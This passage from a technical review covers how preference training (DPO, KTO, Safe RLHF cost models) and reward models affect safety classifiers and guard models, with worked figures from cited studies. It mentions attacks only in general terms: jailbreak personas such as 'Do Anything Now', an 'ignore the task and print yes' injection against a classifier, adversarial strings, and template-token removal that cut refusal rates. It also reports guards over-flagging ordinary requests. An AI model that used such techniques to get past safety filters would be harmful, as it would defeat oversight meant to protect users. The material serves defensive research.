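| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The Yes-over-No rows are the closest to a guard's verdict. Razin and colleagues class the result as benign because the tokens that gained probability mean the same as "Yes", but it may not be benign for a guard. If software reads the score from the probability of one exact token, the score would fall from 0.99 to 0.03, and a strict parser could reject a lower-case "yes". Dividing that token's probability by the combined probability of the two labels would protect the score, since their ratio still moved the right way. A classification head with only two outputs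 avoids the problem because all the probability is split between them.

Training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can make "Yes" more likely. Razin and colleagues attribute this to how language models score tokens. A model stores a vector for each token and scores the token by how well that vector lines up with the model's internal state. DPO moves the state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's. If the two tokens are similar, much of what their vectors share cancels, and the remaining direction may favour unrelated or even opposite tokens.

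Longer outputs add another difficulty. If a chosen and a rejected output share the same 200-token explanation and differ only in the final verdict, the explanation has the same probability in both and cancels out. The loss therefore doesn't depend on how likely the model is to write that explanation. Pal and colleagues, who proposed a DPO variant called DPOP in 2024, suggested that displacement comes from pairs with a small edit distance, where few changes turn one output into the other.

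Razin and colleagues tested this idea against their own measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. It uses the vectors *h* that represent the model's internal state before each token:

$$\text{CHES}(y^+, y^-) = \Big\langle \sum_k h^+_k,\; \sum_{k} h^-_{k} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_k h^+_k \Big\|^2$$

A high CHES score means the model represents the two outputs similarly. The researchers ran DPO on sets of 512 pairs at different levels of similarity. The chosen responses lost more probability in sets with higher CHES scores, while edit distance did not predict the drop. But the pairs were chat responses, not explanations that differ only in their verdict, so Pal and colleagues' concern may still apply to guards.

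In a larger experiment, displacement made two safety-trained chat models refuse unsafe prompts less often. Razin and colleagues had the models each write two responses to every prompt, and marked refusals as preferred over other responses. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so a separate model picked the better one. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

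Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have lower CHES scores and cause less displacement. Verdict pairs are similar because one output is right and the other is wrong. The riskier pairs for a guard model are probably those where both explanations reach the correct verdict and the developer prefers the shorter or clearer one.

Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall in refusals, as did adding an SFT term for the chosen output to the DPO loss. Filtering the pairs this way raised the refusal rate more. For a one-token verdict, the SFT term is cross-entropy on the label, so adding it works by restoring label training. In the earlier example, adding it at equal weight raises the starting weight of the wrong item to 1.00, against 0.10 for the right one, and lowers the optimum for the 60–40 split from 98% to about 61%.

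Another DPO variant, identity preference optimization (IPO), limits how far apart the chosen and rejected outputs can move. *Suan* (2026) describes this as protection against overfitting to the preference data. IPO does not prevent displacement, since Razin and colleagues found similar results with it in their one-token tests.

### Adding an absolute label

Response generation also needs absolute labels, because a developer wants to know whether a chat model's response is acceptable as well as which of two responses is less bad. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a cost model for this purpose. Crowdworkers marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 harm categories, then ranked responses to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

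The cost model assigns a number *C* to each response, and the number should be positive if the response is harmful and negative if it is safe. For a pair in which *y_h* is the more harmful response and *y_l* the less harmful one, the loss is

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(C(y_h)-C(y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_h\,C(y_h)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(y_l)\big)$$

Here *s* is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the Bradley-Terry ranking loss, and the other two penalise costs with the wrong sign.

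Suppose *y_h* is harmful and *y_l* is safe. A model that gives them costs of 3 and 1 ranks them correctly but puts both on the harmful side of zero. Its ranking loss is 0.13 and its sign loss is 1.36. If both costs drop by 2, to 1 and −1, the sign loss falls to 0.63 but the ranking loss doesn't change, so training on pairs alone would not favor either solution. Dai and colleagues interpret the sign terms as comparisons with an imaginary response on the boundary between safe and harmful, whose cost is zero for every prompt. Because that cost is fixed, the model can no longer add *f(x)* to the other costs without changing the loss.

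On test data from all three rounds of training, Dai and colleagues' cost model classified 85.8% of responses correctly as safe or harmful and ranked 70.4% of pairs correctly. The ranking result is better than it looks, because crowdworkers agreed with one another on safety only 66.5% of the time. When the researchers replaced the cost model with the output of an ordinary safety classifier, training was much less efficient at making their chat model harmless. This supports combining rankings with labels to train a chat model, which benefits from knowing which of two safe responses is safer, but it does not show that rankings improve the classification of responses as safe or harmful.

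Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that training on rankings as well as labels can make a cost model score a safe response as harmful. In their example, one very safe response has a fixed cost of −0.9, and annotators always consider another safe response slightly more harmful. Five responses produce ten pairs but only five labels, so the ranking terms outnumber the label terms two to one. Pandit and colleagues calculate that this pushes the second response's cost to about +0.1, which counts as harmful.

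The calculation depends on counting each label once per response. Dai and colleagues' published loss includes the sign terms in every pair, so it repeats the labels as often as the rankings. With that count, the second response settles at −0.45. The rankings still pull a safe response towards the boundary, but in this example not across it.

Pandit and colleagues also trained a cost model with binary cross-entropy on 2,500 labelled items and no rankings. They compared it with the Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 responses from the Safe RLHF chat model. Their model classified 786 responses as safe, and human experts agreed on 714. The Safe RLHF cost model classified only 94 as safe, and the experts agreed on 86. About nine in ten of each model's safe labels were correct, but the Safe RLHF cost model wrongly flagged at least 628 harmless responses.

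One of its false alarms was a reply to a novelist who asked how a character could pick a lock. The reply recommended calling a locksmith. Pandit and colleagues attribute such errors to keywords like "lock". A misplaced zero would also produce this pattern, and the experiment cannot separate the causes, because the two models had different training data as well as different losses. Dai and colleagues measured 85.8% accuracy on their own data, which suggests that the change of test data matters too.

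Annotators have to answer separate questions for the ranking and the label. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, note that the most helpful response to a dangerous prompt is often the most unsafe one, so a developer who treated "preferred" as "safe" would give a guard many reversed labels. The dataset they use, PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, has about 30,000 entries, each recording which of two responses is more helpful and, independently, whether each response is safe.

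*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) presents the full dataset, which also has 19 harm categories and three severity levels. Minor harm is short-term and affects individuals, who can recover without outside help. Moderate harm usually involves breaking the law and requires professional or government intervention. Severe harm is widespread and long-lasting, often affects groups and requires national or international resources. A guard developer could train on the categories directly and use the severity levels to penalize some errors more than others. Neither the DPO loss nor the Safe RLHF cost loss has a term for severity.

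SafeDPO uses the safety labels to edit preference pairs before training a chat model. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, the method starts with pairs ranked by helpfulness and adds a safety margin to the DPO loss:

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(u + C(s^+ - s^-)\big)$$

Here *u* is the usual DPO difference, *s* is 1 for an unsafe output and 0 for a safe one, and *C* is now a constant that sets the margin's size. If the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, the developer swaps them to make the safe one the chosen output. If both are unsafe, the developer drops the pair. When the chosen output is safe and the rejected one is unsafe, the margin subtracts *C* from *u*, so the model has to separate them further before the loss becomes small. With *C* = 2, such a pair has a weight of 0.88*β* at the start of training, compared with 0.50*β* without the margin.

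The table compares how SafeDPO and the Safe RLHF cost model use the same labels.

| More helpful response | Other response | SafeDPO | Sign terms in the Safe RLHF cost model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Keeps the helpfulness order | Push both costs below zero |
| Safe | Unsafe | Keeps the order and adds a margin | Push the safe cost below zero and the unsafe one above |
| Unsafe | Safe | Swaps the order and adds a margin | Push the safe cost below zero and the unsafe one above |
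| Unsafe | Unsafe | Drops the pair | Push both costs above zero |

Dropping pairs of unsafe responses makes sense for a chat model, which should write neither, but for a guard it would discard two labelled violations. SafeDPO also doesn't give the chat model a score with a fixed zero, since the labels only determine which response is preferred and by how much. Developers can combine the two approaches by using a cost model to select the pairs. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) does this before DPO begins, treating responses with a negative cost as safe. It then trains a chat model that doesn't need the cost model once deployed.

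### Preferences as data for a classifier

Discriminative models, which score or classify an input without generating text, can also learn from preferences. A cost model, for example, outputs one number and is trained partly on preferences. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, argue that the type of model determines which training techniques are feasible. For example, they say it makes no sense to write prompts for a random forest, an older kind of classifier. They define preference pairs as ranked responses and list DPO and RLHF as the methods that use them, which could give the impression that preferences are useful only for generative models.

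Reward models, which learn from preference pairs, are a counterexample. Rafailov and colleagues describe the usual design as a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. The reward models from Safe RLHF ranked between 74% and 78% of test pairs correctly. The DPO formula also works for a classification head, because the head gives each label a probability and the earlier two-label derivation applies unchanged.

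What a discriminative model learns from preferences depends on what annotators compare. A preference for the correct label over the wrong one only restates the label. If annotators instead judge which of two unsafe responses is more harmful, the comparison ranks them by severity, which two "unsafe" labels don't. A developer could use this ranking to decide which flagged items human reviewers see first, but would still need labelled examples to decide which items to flag.

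## How models trained for response quality perform as classifiers

An operator can ask a chat model to judge content instead of training a guard model. Researchers call this zero-shot classification if the prompt contains no labelled examples, and few-shot if it contains some. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) reports that large proprietary models agree closely with human moderators on explicit toxicity, and are often more consistent than crowdworkers, though not always more accurate. It also reports that with a few examples in the prompt, these models can match specialist models on hate speech benchmarks.

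A general model can match a dedicated guard at recognising refusals. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026) tested two models as automatic judges of whether Arabic responses were refusals, using human labels on 300 responses. Aya Expanse 32B, a general multilingual chat model, matched the labels on 91.0% of them and the 4B version of Qwen3Guard on 88.7%, a gap too small to show which is better. On Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters, Aya scored 87.5% and Qwen3Guard 77.5%. But Aya is eight times as large, and recognising a refusal doesn't require applying a policy, a task general models did badly at in the SingGuard and OpenAI tests.

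### Using a chat model's safety training to detect toxicity

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, so a chat model should contain some information about what is harmful. *Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) uses this information to find toxic conversations in chatbot training data. It calls this method the refusal approach, although the model doesn't have to refuse anything.

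The researchers show Llama-2-Chat, an older chat model from Meta, a short conversation and ask whether it is safe to generate the next turn. They rescale the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to add up to 1, as an operator can do with Llama Guard's two labels. A conversation counts as toxic if "no" scores at least 0.5. Because the score comes from two fixed tokens, the method classifies the conversation even when the model would have answered the user instead.

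Cheruvu and colleagues tested this on two datasets, each with equal numbers of toxic and harmless conversations. The offensive set has 12,000 toxic conversations, with content such as insults, threats and hate speech. The specialised set has 2,200 toxic conversations, in which the chatbot agrees with a toxic remark, gives a biased opinion or overlooks a user's distress. The table shows results in percent. Those for the chat models are averages over ten wordings of the prompt.

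| Classifier | Recall, offensive | False positive rate, offensive | F1, offensive | F1, specialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 81.9 | 2.45 | 88.8 | 89.4 |
| Llama-2-Chat 13B | 85.8 | 2.05 | 91.2 | 88.5 |
| Llama-2-Chat 70B | 72.9 | 7.22 | 79.6 | 76.2 |
| Vicuna 13B | 68.0 | 13.43 | 73.7 | 68.5 |
| Google's Perspective API | 52.1 | 0.39 | 68.4 | 71.6 |
| OpenAI's moderation API | 55.3 | 0.48 | 71.0 | 78.1 |

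The two smaller Llama models, given no labelled examples, beat both commercial moderation services. They also beat another group's classifier, trained on a separate hate speech dataset, which reached an F1 of 48.9 on the offensive set and 60.2 on the specialised one. Cheruvu and colleagues attribute Llama's lead over Vicuna and other instruction-following models to its safety training, but the models also differ in other ways. The 70B model did worse than the smaller ones, and its recall varied widely with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation of about 19 points.

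The harmless conversations were easy to recognise because they came from PersonaChat, in which crowdworkers make small talk while playing assigned characters. A real platform also has news reports about violence and posts by people quoting the abuse they have received, so the low false positive rates are weak evidence of how often the method would flag legitimate discussion of hate speech.

The even split between toxic and harmless conversations also favours Llama. If only 100 of 10,000 conversations were toxic and the error rates stayed the same, Llama-2-Chat 13B would flag about 86 toxic conversations and 203 harmless ones, for an F1 of 0.44. OpenAI's service would flag about 55 toxic conversations and 48 harmless ones, for an F1 of 0.55. The ranking reverses because the commercial services use a stricter threshold. Perspective returns a score, so an operator could lower the threshold to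 catch more toxic conversations, but Cheruvu and colleagues tested only a threshold of 0.5.

Part of the gap on the specialised set probably comes from a difference in policy. Toxicity filters mostly detect abusive language, and a chatbot can overlook a user's distress without using any. OpenAI's service caught 83.7% of the biased opinions but only 36.5% of the responses that overlooked a user's distress, and Perspective caught 19.7% of those responses.

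Attackers can also target the classifier. The researchers tried adding an instruction to ignore the task and print "yes", but this failed because their prompt puts the classification question after the conversation. They report that recall would have dropped by 37.9% without that arrangement. Another attack, which used full access to the model to search for a misleading string of text, reduced recall by 52.2%.

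### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

Whether a chat model refuses a request does not always show whether it judged the request harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) presents evidence that chat models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. The researchers examined the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, at the end of the user's instruction and again after the few special tokens that the model's software adds to mark where the instruction ends. At the first point, the states clustered by whether the instruction was harmful, and at the second, by whether the model went on to refuse. The two groupings were not always strongly correlated.

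Removing the added tokens lowered the rate at which the models refused harmful instructions from 96.0% to 58.9% for Llama 3 8B Instruct, from 98.0% to 81.3% for Qwen2 7B Instruct and from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2 Chat 7B. The instructions were just as harmful as before, so this formatting change would have made a guard that relied on refusals miss many more of them. In a task designed to tell the two representations apart, directly pushing the model's internal state in the "harmful" direction had the opposite effect on the reply from pushing it in the "refusal" direction.

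Cheruvu and colleagues ask the model about safety instead of waiting for it to refuse, so their method may draw more on the model's representation of harmfulness, but they didn't test this. Hu and colleagues' 2024 method does use refusal tokens and, according to Cheruvu and colleagues, needs labelled data to set the decision boundary.

An operator who reads verdicts from complete replies also has to decide what counts as a refusal. Zbib and colleagues' two annotators agreed on this for 89.0% of responses. In the annotated sample, 44 responses to harmful prompts did not effectively refuse. Of these, 25 were harmful, nine mixed a refusal with harmful content or leaked some of it, six were confused or irrelevant, and four redirected the user to something safe. Treating every reply without a refusal as a "safe" verdict would give all four kinds the same label.

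Refusals also follow the chat developer's policy, which may differ from the operator's. A chat model that writes the car-chase story would in effect label the request safe, even if the operator's policy prohibits it.

A model's internal states may be more useful for classification than its replies. Zbib and colleagues scored items by how far the model's state lay in a "refusal" direction, which they found using 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign prompts. In the five models they tested, a random harmful item had a 91% to 96% chance of scoring higher than a random benign one. But each model needed its own threshold, which the researchers set using another 512 labelled prompts.

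### Preference training can move the threshold without improving discrimination

In their main experiment, Zbib and colleagues tested how training changes refusals. They used AraSafe, a set of 10,823 benign and 1,254 harmful human-written Arabic prompts. If a refusal counts as an "unsafe" verdict, the refusal rate on harmful prompts is the model's recall, and the rate on benign prompts is its false positive rate. Before any further training, Qwen2.5 7B refused 69.9% of the harmful prompts and 8.3% of the benign ones. Fanar, an Arabic-centred model, refused 74.7% and 28.8%.

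SFT on refusals alone made all five models refuse more than 80% of benign prompts within 30 training steps. Recall was also very high, but a model that refuses almost everything is useless as a classifier. Adding helpful answers to the training data lowered the benign refusal rates to between 14% and 23%.

They then applied DPO with 10,000 pairs for harmful prompts and 10,000 for benign ones. For harmful prompts, the chosen output was a refusal and the rejected one was a harmful response. For benign prompts, in the version reported here, the chosen output was a helpful answer and the rejected one was a refusal.

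The table gives the refusal rates on benign prompts, then on harmful ones. The last column is calculated from these rates and is not a result from Zbib and colleagues. It shows how many harmful prompts the SFT model would have refused if only the threshold had been changed, so that its benign refusal rate matched the DPO model's.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | Harmful prompts refused if only the threshold had moved |
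|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.6% / 92.4% | 13.7% / 89.5% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 22.6% / 92.8% | 17.9% / 86.1% | 90.2% |
| ALLaM 7B | 16.5% / 92.3% | 16.3% / 88.1% | 92.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.0% / 92.8% | 31.3% / 96.2% | 96.0% |

Suppose the model gives every prompt a refusal score and refuses when the score is above a threshold. If training lowers all the scores by the same amount, the model refuses fewer benign prompts and fewer harmful ones, which is the same effect as raising the threshold. The model gets better at telling harmful prompts from benign ones only if training moves the two groups' scores further apart.

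Signal detection theory measures this distance with the quantity

$$d' = z(H) - z(B)$$

*H* and *B* are the refusal rates on harmful and benign prompts, and *z* converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, moving the refusal threshold changes *H* and *B* but not *d′*. For Qwen 7B, *d′* was 2.33 before DPO and 2.35 after. DPO made this model refuse less often, but hardly any better at telling harmful prompts from benign ones.

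Llama moved the other way, refusing more of both kinds of prompt, and its results also matched those of a threshold change almost exactly. ALLaM and Qwen 3B refused harmful prompts about four percentage points less often than they would have after a threshold change alone, so DPO may have made them slightly worse at discriminating. Zbib and colleagues could not measure Fanar in the same way.

The change would still look like an improvement on some metrics. If refusals count as "unsafe" verdicts, Qwen 7B's F1 on AraSafe rises from 0.52 to 0.58, because the model now refuses fewer benign prompts, which outnumber harmful ones by almost nine to one. An operator could have got nearly the same gain by adjusting a threshold on the SFT model, if that model provided a suitable score.

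SFT, by contrast, improved discrimination. With its threshold set to refuse 18.6% of benign prompts, the original Qwen 7B would have refused about 84.5% of harmful ones, compared with 92.4% after SFT. DPO may have added so little because its harmful prompts came from the same translated dataset as SFT's. The pairs again showed the model which prompts to refuse, but may not have taught it much about what makes a prompt harmful.

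These calculations depend on the assumption of normal distributions, and most of the DPO results come from a single training run. The automatic judge also made errors. On a balanced part of the human-checked sample, its labels gave refusal rates of 16.7% for benign prompts and 82.0% for harmful ones, compared with 23.3% and 76.7% from the human labels.

Training on one form of Arabic gave limited protection in another. After SFT, Qwen 7B refused only 43.3% of harmful Arabizi prompts, up from 30.0%, though the researchers had created these prompts artificially. ALLaM and Llama refused more of them, but they also refused 43% and 57% of benign Arabizi prompts, respectively.

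### Reward models as judges of explanations

A reward model gives each response a score, so a developer might use one to choose between explanations written by a guard model. *HARM* (Vecchi, Britto and colleagues, 2026) argues that general reward models are unsuitable for this when the content is hateful. One of its examples is a joke that dark humour is like a job because not everyone gets it. The joke relies on a stereotype about race and unemployment, so an explanation has to mention the stereotype to show why the joke is offensive. But a reward model trained to prefer safe language may give an explanation that mentions it a lower score.

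The researchers started with 30,899 social media posts that people had annotated for offensiveness, the group targeted and the stereotype implied. Four language models each wrote three explanations of every post, 370,788 in total. For the first explanation, the model saw only the post. For the second, it also saw whether people considered the post offensive. For the third, it saw the targeted group and the stereotype as well.

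Vecchi and colleagues expected that explanations written with more information would be better, and tested how often each scorer preferred them. They also asked crowdworkers to rank the explanations for 200 posts by how faithfully each one explained its post.

| Scorer | Label preferred to post only | Full context preferred to post only | Full context preferred to label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four chat models as judges, average | 19% | 18% | 11% |
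| URM, a general reward model | 58% | 44% | 23% |
| ArmoRM, a general reward model | 62% | 49% | 28% |
| HARM | 73% | 87% | 79% |
| Crowdworkers, offensive posts | 48% | 60% | 59% |
| Crowdworkers, other posts | 64% | 63% | 52% |

The clearest problem is in the last column, where crowdworkers preferred the explanation with full context for 59% of offensive posts, but ArmoRM preferred it for only 28% and URM for 23%. Both reward models also tended to give higher scores to text that a separate classifier rated inoffensive. Sanitised explanations received rewards 37% higher on average than the originals. The chat models' very low figures may be partly due to ties, since judges that score against a rubric often give two texts the same mark.

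HARM, the researchers' own reward model, builds on ArmoRM, which rates text on several attributes, such as helpfulness and truthfulness, and combines the ratings into one score. HARM keeps these ratings but learns new weights for them, using a Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of explanations. It has one set of weights for offensive posts and another for the rest, and learns how to mix the two sets.

HARM's 79% is not very impressive, because it was trained to prefer explanations with more context and then tested on whether it did so. The crowdworkers had only a modest preference for these explanations. They put all three explanations in the expected order for 21% of offensive posts, compared with about 17% for random ranking. The experiment provides good evidence that general reward models penalise the mention of stereotypes, but weaker evidence that explanations with more context are usually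 better. It also tested the ranking of explanations, not whether reward models can decide which posts are hateful.

This matters most to guard developers when two explanations reach the same correct verdict. If they use a general reward model to choose between the explanations, preference training could make the guard give vague reasons for its decisions.

### A reward model that contradicts its own training data

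Reward models can also disagree with the preferences they were trained on. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied a reward model that OpenAssistant, an open-source project, had trained on several datasets, including 160,800 preference pairs from Anthropic about helpfulness and harmlessness. Revel and colleagues compared the model's scores for both responses in every pair with those of an earlier version not trained on Anthropic's data.

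In 57% of pairs, the earlier version gave the higher score to the response people had chosen. The later version did so in 74% and disagreed with people's choice in the other 26%. That 26% consists of 18% where both versions disagreed with people and 8% where the earlier version had agreed with them and training reversed its ranking.

Some of these contradictions may be errors in the human preferences. The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo to judge whether each response was helpful and harmless, and it rated both responses the same in 73% of pairs. Where it favoured one, its choice matched the human preference for 86% of the pairs that both reward models had ranked correctly, but for only 34% of those that both had ranked incorrectly. The low agreement might instead reflect biases that the reward models share with GPT-4 Turbo, but the researchers also found many pairs hard to tell apart. A reward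 model that agreed with every human preference in this data would also have learned the noise.

Revel and colleagues also estimated how much individual features contributed to the score. After training on Anthropic's data, a harmless response scored 2.09 points higher than a harmful one, all else being equal, while in the earlier version it had scored 0.85 points lower. The model therefore learned to reward harmlessness, but the estimate compares responses after adjusting for the prompt, so it gives no cut-off that would work across prompts. Eloquence added 0.81 points, so a well-written harmful response could make up some of the difference.

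Tone also affected the rankings. The researchers had a language model rewrite a random 1% of the pairs in a different style while keeping their meaning. Agreement with the human choices fell to 71%, and changes in how positive a response sounded were associated with new errors. A moderation score should not depend on how positive the text sounds, since a friendly message can still contain instructions for a crime.

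### Calibration after post-training

If an operator uses a chat model's token probabilities as scores, it matters whether post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a chat model, has distorted them. Researchers often measure this with expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the model's predictions into groups by confidence, then compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

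$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\right|$$

Here *n_m* is the number of predictions in group *m*, and *N* is the total. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions, which fall into two groups. In the first group of 600, its average confidence is 95% and 85% of its predictions are right. In the second group of 400, its average confidence is 60% and 55% are right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of zero.

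*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured ECE at each stage of post-training for LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model. The model predicted the next token of a text, completed factual statements from Wikipedia and answered multiple-choice questions. Instruction tuning (SFT on instructions and responses) generally made calibration worse. Calibration worsened most with Alpaca, a dataset generated by an OpenAI model, and less with instructions and responses written by volunteers. Longer training usually worsened it further.

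The researchers then applied RLHF to the model they had trained on Alpaca, using a reward model based on GPT-4's rankings of responses. ECE did not rise significantly, even after three passes through the data. However, this stage used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of extra ones. In their instruction-tuning experiments, LoRA had prevented most of the damage to calibration. It is therefore unclear whether RLHF is harmless or whether LoRA protected the model. The model had also lost much of its calibration before RLHF began.

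In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) say that instruction tuning and RLHF both hurt calibration, even when accuracy improves. Their position paper has no new experiments, and they cite OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report for this claim. The two papers agree about instruction tuning, but their evidence on RLHF comes from very different models, so RLHF could have damaged GPT-4's calibration without damaging that of a small model trained with LoRA.

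Neither paper reports a test on content moderation. Calibration on multiple-choice questions may not carry over to policy decisions, where violations are rare and people disagree about the correct label. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that confidence written in a chat model's output, such as "I am 80% sure", is sometimes better calibrated than the model's token probabilities, so an operator could try both.

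Developers publish little to help operators choose. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the technical reports and model cards for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Operators who want to treat a chat model's score as the probability of a violation will have to check it against their own labelled content.

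## Training guards on pairs of correct and incorrect verdicts

Developers usually train a guard with DPO in three steps. They first use SFT to teach the model the policy and the output format. They then sample several outputs for each training item, each typically containing an explanation and a verdict, and compare the verdicts with the item's label. Finally, they run DPO on pairs in which the chosen output reaches the correct verdict and the rejected one does not.

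Sampling from the model gives developers mistakes that it actually makes. A mistake invented by hand may be one the model would never make, in which case lowering its probability changes little. DPO also initially gives every pair the same weight, however hard the item, so developers have to decide which items deserve attention.

### Four chat models and 400 queries

Kazemi Rad and colleagues studied guards that screen user requests, comparing SFT alone with SFT followed by DPO or KTO. They tuned four chat models: Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B. The guard had to write a short explanation, followed by a verdict on whether the request broke the policy.

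The training set had 400 queries, half of them safe. The other half came from public collections of malicious questions and jailbreaks, including "Do Anything Now" prompts, which tell a chat model to play a character that has no rules. Mixtral wrote a first answer to each query, and the researchers corrected these answers by hand to produce the chosen outputs.

They also prepared three rejected outputs for each query, 1,200 in all. Some had wrong reasoning and a wrong verdict. Others had partly correct reasoning and could end in either verdict. Still others were long answers without the required fields. The researchers reused some of Mixtral's mistakes, but most of the rejected outputs were synthetic, unlike in the usual recipe.

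The test set had about 6,800 prompts, again half of them safe. SFT produced most of the improvement in all four models, and DPO and KTO added what the researchers call marginal gains. KTO did slightly better than DPO on F1 and recall for three models, but DPO did better on Llama 3, which gave the best guard overall. The table compares this guard's scores with those of two existing guards, in percent. Llama Guard 2 had an extra category describing the study's policy, and DeBERTaV3 is a small classifier that detects prompt injection, where an attacker tries to override a system's instructions.

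| Guard | Test prompts | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B after SFT and DPO | All | 93.3 | 0.8 | 96.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | All | 54.2 | 2.2 | 69.2 |
| Llama 3 8B after SFT and DPO | Jailbreaks and safe prompts | 93.2 | 0.8 | 96.1 |
| DeBERTaV3 | Jailbreaks and safe prompts | 71.2 | 3.3 | 81.4 |

Kazemi Rad and colleagues describe some of these differences with percentages that are easy to misread. Their guard's recall is 93.3% and Llama Guard 2's is 54.2%, an improvement of 39 percentage points, or 72%. They report it as 172%, which is the ratio of the two recalls. The false positive rate fell from 2.2% to 0.8%, or by 64%. They report a 275% reduction, but no rate can fall by more than 100%.

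The same problem probably affects their figures for SFT, which they say raised F1 by up to 227% and recall by up to 344%. If these are also ratios, and both come from one model with few false alarms, recall rose from about 27% to 92% and F1 from about 42% to 96%. If they were percentage increases, recall after SFT would have been only about 52%, which is hard to reconcile with the marginal gains that followed.

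The base model mattered about as much as the preference stage. Mistral 7B after SFT alone, which took only two hours, had a slightly higher F1 than Mixtral after SFT and KTO.

Tuning also increased false alarms for almost every model. Llama 3's false positive rate was 0.1% before tuning, 0.8% after SFT and DPO, and 1.6% after SFT and KTO. Even 0.8% is a lot when violations are rare. If ten of 1,000 requests were violations, the DPO guard would catch about nine of them and wrongly flag about eight harmless requests.

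The real rate could be higher, because Mixtral wrote the safe prompts in both the training set and the test set. The researchers wanted everyday queries that clearly differed from attacks, and these are easier to classify than many requests a real assistant receives. The guard also had an advantage over Llama Guard 2 and DeBERTaV3 because it had trained on the collections of attacks that supplied the test set.

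Some false alarms were still on ordinary requests. A user with Parkinson's disease asked for a workaround because typing account details was difficult. The KTO version of Llama 3 flagged "workaround" as a possible attempt to bypass security. It also flagged a question about changing a username and the complaint "run out of jokes already". The untuned model had flagged none of the three.

### Pairs that share a verdict

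Kazemi Rad and colleagues print four of their pairs, only two of which contrast a correct verdict with an incorrect one. One is the car-chase request, and in the other a user asks the assistant to play a character called "family friendly artificial intelligence". Mixtral judged this request safe, but the researchers' answer flags it because jailbreaks often start by giving the model a new persona.

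In the remaining two pairs, both outputs label the request a policy violation. One request, surrounded by stray symbols, is for a pornographic poem. Mixtral flagged the explicit language, and the researchers' preferred explanation adds that the symbols could be a prompt injection. The other request is for a marketing campaign that exploits vulnerable people. In the preferred explanation for that request, the researchers mainly removed Mixtral's word-for-word repetition of the request.

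These are preferences about response quality. They teach the guard to recognise more of an attack or to write a shorter explanation, and either might improve later verdicts, but they don't contrast a right verdict with a wrong one. Similarly, a rejected output without the required fields mainly teaches the format. The researchers don't say how many of the 1,200 rejected outputs are of each kind. They tested DPO on a mixture of preferences, so a set made up only of verdict pairs might have done better or worse.

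A correct verdict doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. One test prompt began with text about "cyberchess" and ended by asking how to create a fake persona to manipulate someone. After KTO, Llama 3 flagged the prompt but described it as a request for help planning self-harm or suicide. This counts as a success in the F1 score, but a human reviewer who relied on the explanation might send the user to a crisis service.

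### KTO and single marks

The KTO loss, which Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed in 2024, starts from the same log ratio as DPO but applies it to one output at a time:

$$r = \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

DPO compares this value for the chosen output with the value for the rejected one. KTO compares it with a reference point *z₀*, an estimate of how far the model has moved from the reference model on average. The losses for good and bad outputs are

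$$L_{\text{good}} = \lambda_{G}\left[1-\sigma\big(\beta(r-z_0)\big)\right], \qquad L_{\text{bad}} = \lambda_{B}\left[1-\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r)\big)\right]$$

The first loss falls as a good output becomes more likely relative to the reference point, and the second falls as a bad output becomes less likely. The weights *λ_G* and *λ_B* set how much each kind of output counts. A developer can follow prospect theory by making *λ_B* larger, so that bad outputs count more.

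KTO may have two advantages over DPO for training a guard. If all the sampled outputs for an item are wrong, DPO can't form a pair until someone writes a correct answer, but KTO can use the wrong outputs as bad examples. A developer could also weight missed violations more heavily than false alarms. The standard KTO loss applies the same *λ_B* to every bad output, so this would require adding only one weight.

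KTO also behaves differently when training keeps moving an output the wrong way. The influence of an output on training is proportional to

$$\lambda\,\beta\,\sigma(u)\big(1-\sigma(u)\big), \qquad u=\beta(r-z_0)$$

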